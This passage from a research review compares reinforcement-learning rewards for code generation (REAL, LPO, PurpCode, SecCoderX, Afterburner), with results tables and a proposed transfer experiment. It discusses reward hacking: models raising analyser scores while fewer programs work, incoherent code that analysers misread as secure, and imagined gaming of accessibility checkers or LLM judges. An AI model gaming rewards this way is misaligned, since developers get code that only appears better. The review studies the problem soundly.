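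Sijwali and Saha present their experiment as a pilot, and it was too small to show whether this matters. On 20 problems, the best variant wrote valid syntax 60% of the time, up from 45%, while two others fell to 15% and 25%. The best variant passed at least one test on one problem. Bandit reported no security issues in any program, including the many that weren't valid Python, so the security part of the reward couldn't distinguish the variants.

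### Rewarding tests and quality together

Yao and colleagues' full method, REAL, scores a program by a weighted average of its test score and a yes-or-no result from a detector. Code that won't run gets −1. For security, they built a static detector covering 18 types of weakness. For maintainability, they used MyPy, which checks the types of values in Python programs. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results on 85 database tasks and 519 programming problems.

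| Reward | Database: working | Database: secure | Database: both | Problems: working | Problems: no MyPy errors | Problems: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| Tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| Detector only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Tests and detector | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

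Combining the rewards reduced functional correctness very little compared with training on tests alone. Asking for maintainable code in the prompt raised the last column only to 16.0%, and training on curated solutions raised it to 46.6%. On a third set of tasks, covering many kinds of security flaw, training on curated solutions produced more working programs than REAL (86.6% against 75.6%) but fewer that were both working and secure (46.3% against 61.6%).

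The detector-only row also shows that a bad reward doesn't always produce empty files, since the 7-billion-parameter model lost only a few working programs. On the programming problems, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, raised its MyPy score to 99.8%, but the share of its programs that worked fell from 19.7% to 4.4%.

REAL's gains are large, but the detectors that provided the reward also measured the result. MyPy flags functions that lack type annotations, so a model can raise its score a great deal just by learning to add them. Annotations do help maintainers, but a high MyPy score doesn't mean the code is well structured or reuses existing helpers.

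Yao and colleagues also trained a model with safety tests as the reward instead of the detector. On the database tasks, 85.9% of the detector-trained model's programs were both working and secure, against 76.5% for the model trained on safety tests. On the broader security tasks, the figures were 61.6% and 31.7%. Scoring with the same detector favours the model trained on it, but that can't fully explain the gap, because this model also passed more functional tests.

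Analysers are attractive partly because they are quick. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, compared five rewards on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The rewards were for answers in the right format, valid syntax, a good score from the analyser Pylint, similarity to a reference solution, and passing tests. On the two models that write code from left to right, running tests roughly doubled training time compared with the simplest rewards, while the Pylint reward added little time.

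Training on Pylint scores sometimes improved correctness as well. One model's success rate on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems, rose from 70.1% to 73.8%. Another's fell from 88.4% to 85.4%, whereas training it with the test reward raised its success rate to 91.5%. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the code became more readable, efficient or maintainable, so their results don't show whether the Pylint reward improved its quality.

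### Training on the lines that differ

A secure program and an insecure one may differ in a single line, but ordinary preference training spreads its adjustments over the whole program. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) introduces localized preference optimization (LPO), which concentrates on the difference. For each pair, it compares the secure version y⁺ with the insecure version y⁻ and marks the tokens that changed. It then tries to increase

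Δ = β × (log-probability of the changed tokens in y⁺ / length of y⁺ − log-probability of the changed tokens in y⁻ / length of y⁻)

where β is a constant. For the download function, nearly all of this pressure would fall on the line that checks the path. A second term trains the model to keep writing the rest of the secure version correctly.

GPT-4o wrote the training data, nearly 10,000 pairs of insecure and secure Python programs covering 431 types of weakness. After one round of corrections, analysers still flagged 12.7% of the supposedly secure programs. The method first trains a model to imitate the secure versions and then applies LPO. The table shows two of the four models. "Insecure" is the share of valid programs that CodeQL or Bandit flagged on a security benchmark, and "correct" is the share of single attempts that succeeded on a separate set of ordinary problems.

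| Training | StarCoder2: insecure | StarCoder2: correct | Mistral: insecure | Mistral: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% | 54.6% | 27.4% |
| Imitation only | 31.6% | 38.2% | 27.4% | 37.1% |
| Imitation, then LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% | 14.7% | 28.7% |

LPO sharply cut the warnings on both models, but it also erased most of the correctness Mistral had gained from imitation. On a second set of ordinary problems, all four models did worse after LPO than after imitation alone, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, credits LPO with improving general code quality. That is true compared with the untrained models, but the survey omits the losses relative to imitation.

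Removing the second term made StarCoder2's code look even safer, with only 8.0% flagged, but its correctness fell to 27.4%. According to the paper, models trained without this term drift towards incoherent code that analysers can misclassify as secure. Because LPO's security and correctness scores come from different tasks, they don't show how many of the apparently secure programs also work.

### What measures outside the training show

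PurpCode provides a better check because its evaluation includes CWEval, whose tests run the programs. The model is first trained on worked examples that identify the relevant security rules before writing code, then trained with rewards on about 143,000 prompts. More than half of these prompts concern code security, and others test ordinary programming. The security reward comes from CodeGuru, Amazon's static analyser. Liu and colleagues compared PurpCode with two earlier methods, SafeCoder and ProSec (which uses preference pairs), on the same 14-billion-parameter model.

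| Training | CodeLMSec: secure | CWEval, Python tasks | HumanEval+: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6% | 48% | 79.9% |
| SafeCoder | 97.9% | 20% | 48.8% |
| ProSec | 52.1% | 56% | 82.3% |
| PurpCode, first stage | 54.7% | 52% | 81.1% |
| PurpCode, both stages | 98.4% | 52% | 82.4% |

PurpCode trained on the CodeGuru analyser, but its score rose 59 points on CodeLMSec, which uses CodeQL, so the model didn't merely learn to satisfy one tool. However, its CWEval score rose only 4 points. SafeCoder scored almost the same as PurpCode on CodeLMSec and by far the worst on CWEval.

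The CWEval scores are imprecise, though. They are all multiples of 4 points, consistent with 25 tasks, so PurpCode's gain is probably one task. A real improvement of 10 points could easily go unnoticed in such a small sample. Liu and colleagues also gave every model a system prompt with general safety guidelines, so their results don't measure the quality of the code models write by default.

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a learned reward. Its method, SecCoderX, first trains an 8-billion-parameter model on human-labelled code to recognise vulnerabilities. On four detection benchmarks, this model found 81% of the vulnerable programs on average, but about 41% of its alarms were false. The model then scored answers to about 24,000 coding prompts in five languages.

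To preserve function without running functional tests during training, SecCoderX penalises programs whose length differs too much from the model's original answer and gives secure programs a bonus for keeping a similar structure. Under its formula, a secure program with the same length and structure as the original scores 8, an insecure one of normal length scores 2, and an empty one scores about −3, so the model has no incentive to write nothing. The formula also discourages the model from reorganising its code, even when the original structure was bad.

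The table gives results for all three models on CWEval, which wasn't part of the training. The last column weights each secure program by the share of functional tests it passed.

| Model | Secure programs | Functional tests passed | Secure and functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 23.5% → 24.4% | 42.5% → 44.9% | 19.0% → 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 32.8% → 42.0% | 59.1% → 56.5% | 30.4% → 34.3% |
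| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 33.6% → 38.7% | 60.2% → 56.1% | 32.9% → 34.3% |

Wu and colleagues report that SecCoderX improves secure, functional code by about 10%, but this is a relative gain that also includes another benchmark. On CWEval alone, the three models' scores changed by −0.9, +3.9 and +1.4 points. SecCoderX does much better than SafeCoder and ProSec, which both lowered the last column for all three models, but its benefit is small on a measure it wasn't trained on.

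The trained models in Kadam's comparison likewise beat best-of-n mostly on warning counts. Kadam also cites work showing that GRPO can make a model's answers longer, especially its wrong ones. Nobody has tested whether the code itself also becomes more verbose, but a developer who trains for security would be wise to check.

### Speed, accessibility and rubrics

Running time is a less artificial reward than a warning count because users experience it. In *Afterburner* (2025), Du, Luu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to improve programs over several rounds. In each round, the model receives its previous program, along with that program's measured running time and memory use, and tries to write a better one. The evaluation used 300 programming problems with about 107 human solutions each.

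In a single attempt, the original model solved 28.0% of the problems, and its programs were on average at least as fast as 12.4% of the human solutions. After ten rounds, a model trained by imitation reached 48.7% and 26.8%. With GRPO, the figures were 61.7% and 45.2%. Part of the gain in speed comes from having more working programs, since a failed program can't match the speed of any human solution.

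The trained model also became less predictable. It was faster than every human solution on 8.0% of the problems, up from 0.7%, but slower than all of them on 7.3%, up from 0.3%. Because the prompts asked for efficient code, these results show only that training can improve speed when the prompt asks for it. The main results include no measure of readability or security, so they would not show whether faster programs had become harder to change.

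An accessibility checker could provide a reward in the same way, but the problems it misses would let a model raise its score without making its pages more accessible. The model could leave every image description blank or pad its pages with harmless elements. Since accessibility Skills sometimes broke working sites, a developer would also have to require that every task on the site still works.

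Rubrics can cover qualities that tools can't check, such as whether a patch reuses the right helper or stays within scope. The reward would be the share of criteria that an LLM judge marks as met, preferably only for patches that pass the tests. Writing the rubrics takes a lot of expert time, as FrontierCode showed, and a judge's errors matter more in training than in evaluation. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of bad patches, a benchmark average hardly changes. But among 64 independent bad attempts, there is a 73% chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁴) that the judge accepts at least one, and training will then reinforce whatever got it accepted. Masud and colleagues add that learned rewards can drift as the models behind them change.

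### Whether one quality carries over to another

There is good evidence of transfer within security. To test LPO on unfamiliar flaws, its developers removed from the training data every type of weakness that appears in two benchmarks. The share of StarCoder2's programs with warnings still fell from 56.3% to 16.6% on one benchmark and from 65.8% to 18.5% on the other. These reductions were nearly 90% as large as those from training on the full data. PurpCode, which trained mainly on Python, also raised security scores in the other languages Liu and colleagues tested, including C, Java and Rust.

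Wu and colleagues' explanation is that models already know how to write secure code, and the reward only has to bring that knowledge out. If so, training might also teach a broader habit of asking what could go wrong before writing code. PurpCode's practice of listing the relevant rules first could plausibly help with labels and slow searches too, provided the model learned the habit and not just the security rules.

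These results are encouraging, but they fall short of showing that training can instil requirements nobody stated. The types of weakness overlap, so a model that has learned to treat user input as unsafe in one setting is already partly prepared for another. The scores also come from analysers, which overstated PurpCode's and SafeCoder's progress.

One reason for doubt is that a screen-reader label, a fast search and a reused helper have little in common with a safe query, or with each other. The collapse on Yao and colleagues' database tasks also shows that a model can lose a good habit when the reward doesn't measure it. Kadam's stronger models were better at optimising code on request, but the code they wrote by default was hardly faster than the weaker models', so a model that can do something won't necessarily do it unasked.

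None of the training studies described here reports a direct test of transfer from one attribute to another. REAL had detectors for both security and maintainability, but in its main results it used each detector only on the tasks meant for it. Ouyang and colleagues come closest. Their Pylint reward sometimes improved correctness, but correctness is the one quality developers already measure. Few of the studies in Kadam's review measured any quality besides their target, so tests of transfer are probably rare throughout the field.

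The case for doubting that training can instil unstated requirements is stronger for now, mainly because the best evidence that it can does not extend beyond a single quality attribute. But the case for doubt is also weak, because most of these experiments used models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to write short programs. A much larger agent that explores a whole project might generalise better.

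### An experiment on unrewarded qualities

A direct test would train several copies of one capable agent on the same tasks for the same number of steps. One copy would be rewarded only for passing functional tests, and another for passing tests and for all four quality attributes. Four more would be rewarded for passing tests and for all but one of the attributes, with a different attribute left out for each copy. Quality would be rewarded only when the code worked, and no task description would mention it.

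Researchers would then measure the omitted attribute with methods that played no part in training: new exploit tests, timing runs on larger data, browser journeys with disabled testers, or later changes to the code. If F is the score after training on tests alone, O the score with the attribute omitted and A the score with all four rewarded, then

transfer = (O − F) / (A − F)

Suppose the accessibility scores are 50 when only tests are rewarded, 56 when everything except accessibility is rewarded, and 80 when everything is rewarded. Transfer is then 6/30 = 0.2, so the other three rewards produced a fifth of the improvement that all four produced together. A value near 1 for every attribute would mean that agents had learned to produce better code in general. A value near 0 would mean that developers have to measure each quality they want, and a negative value would mean that the other rewards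 had made the omitted quality worse.

The experiment would need several training runs per condition, because results can vary by chance. It should also include project conventions invented for the experiment, so that no model could have learned them beforehand. This would be expensive. PurpCode and SecCoderX have released their trained models, so a cheaper first step is to compare those with the models before that training on speed, accessibility and maintainability.
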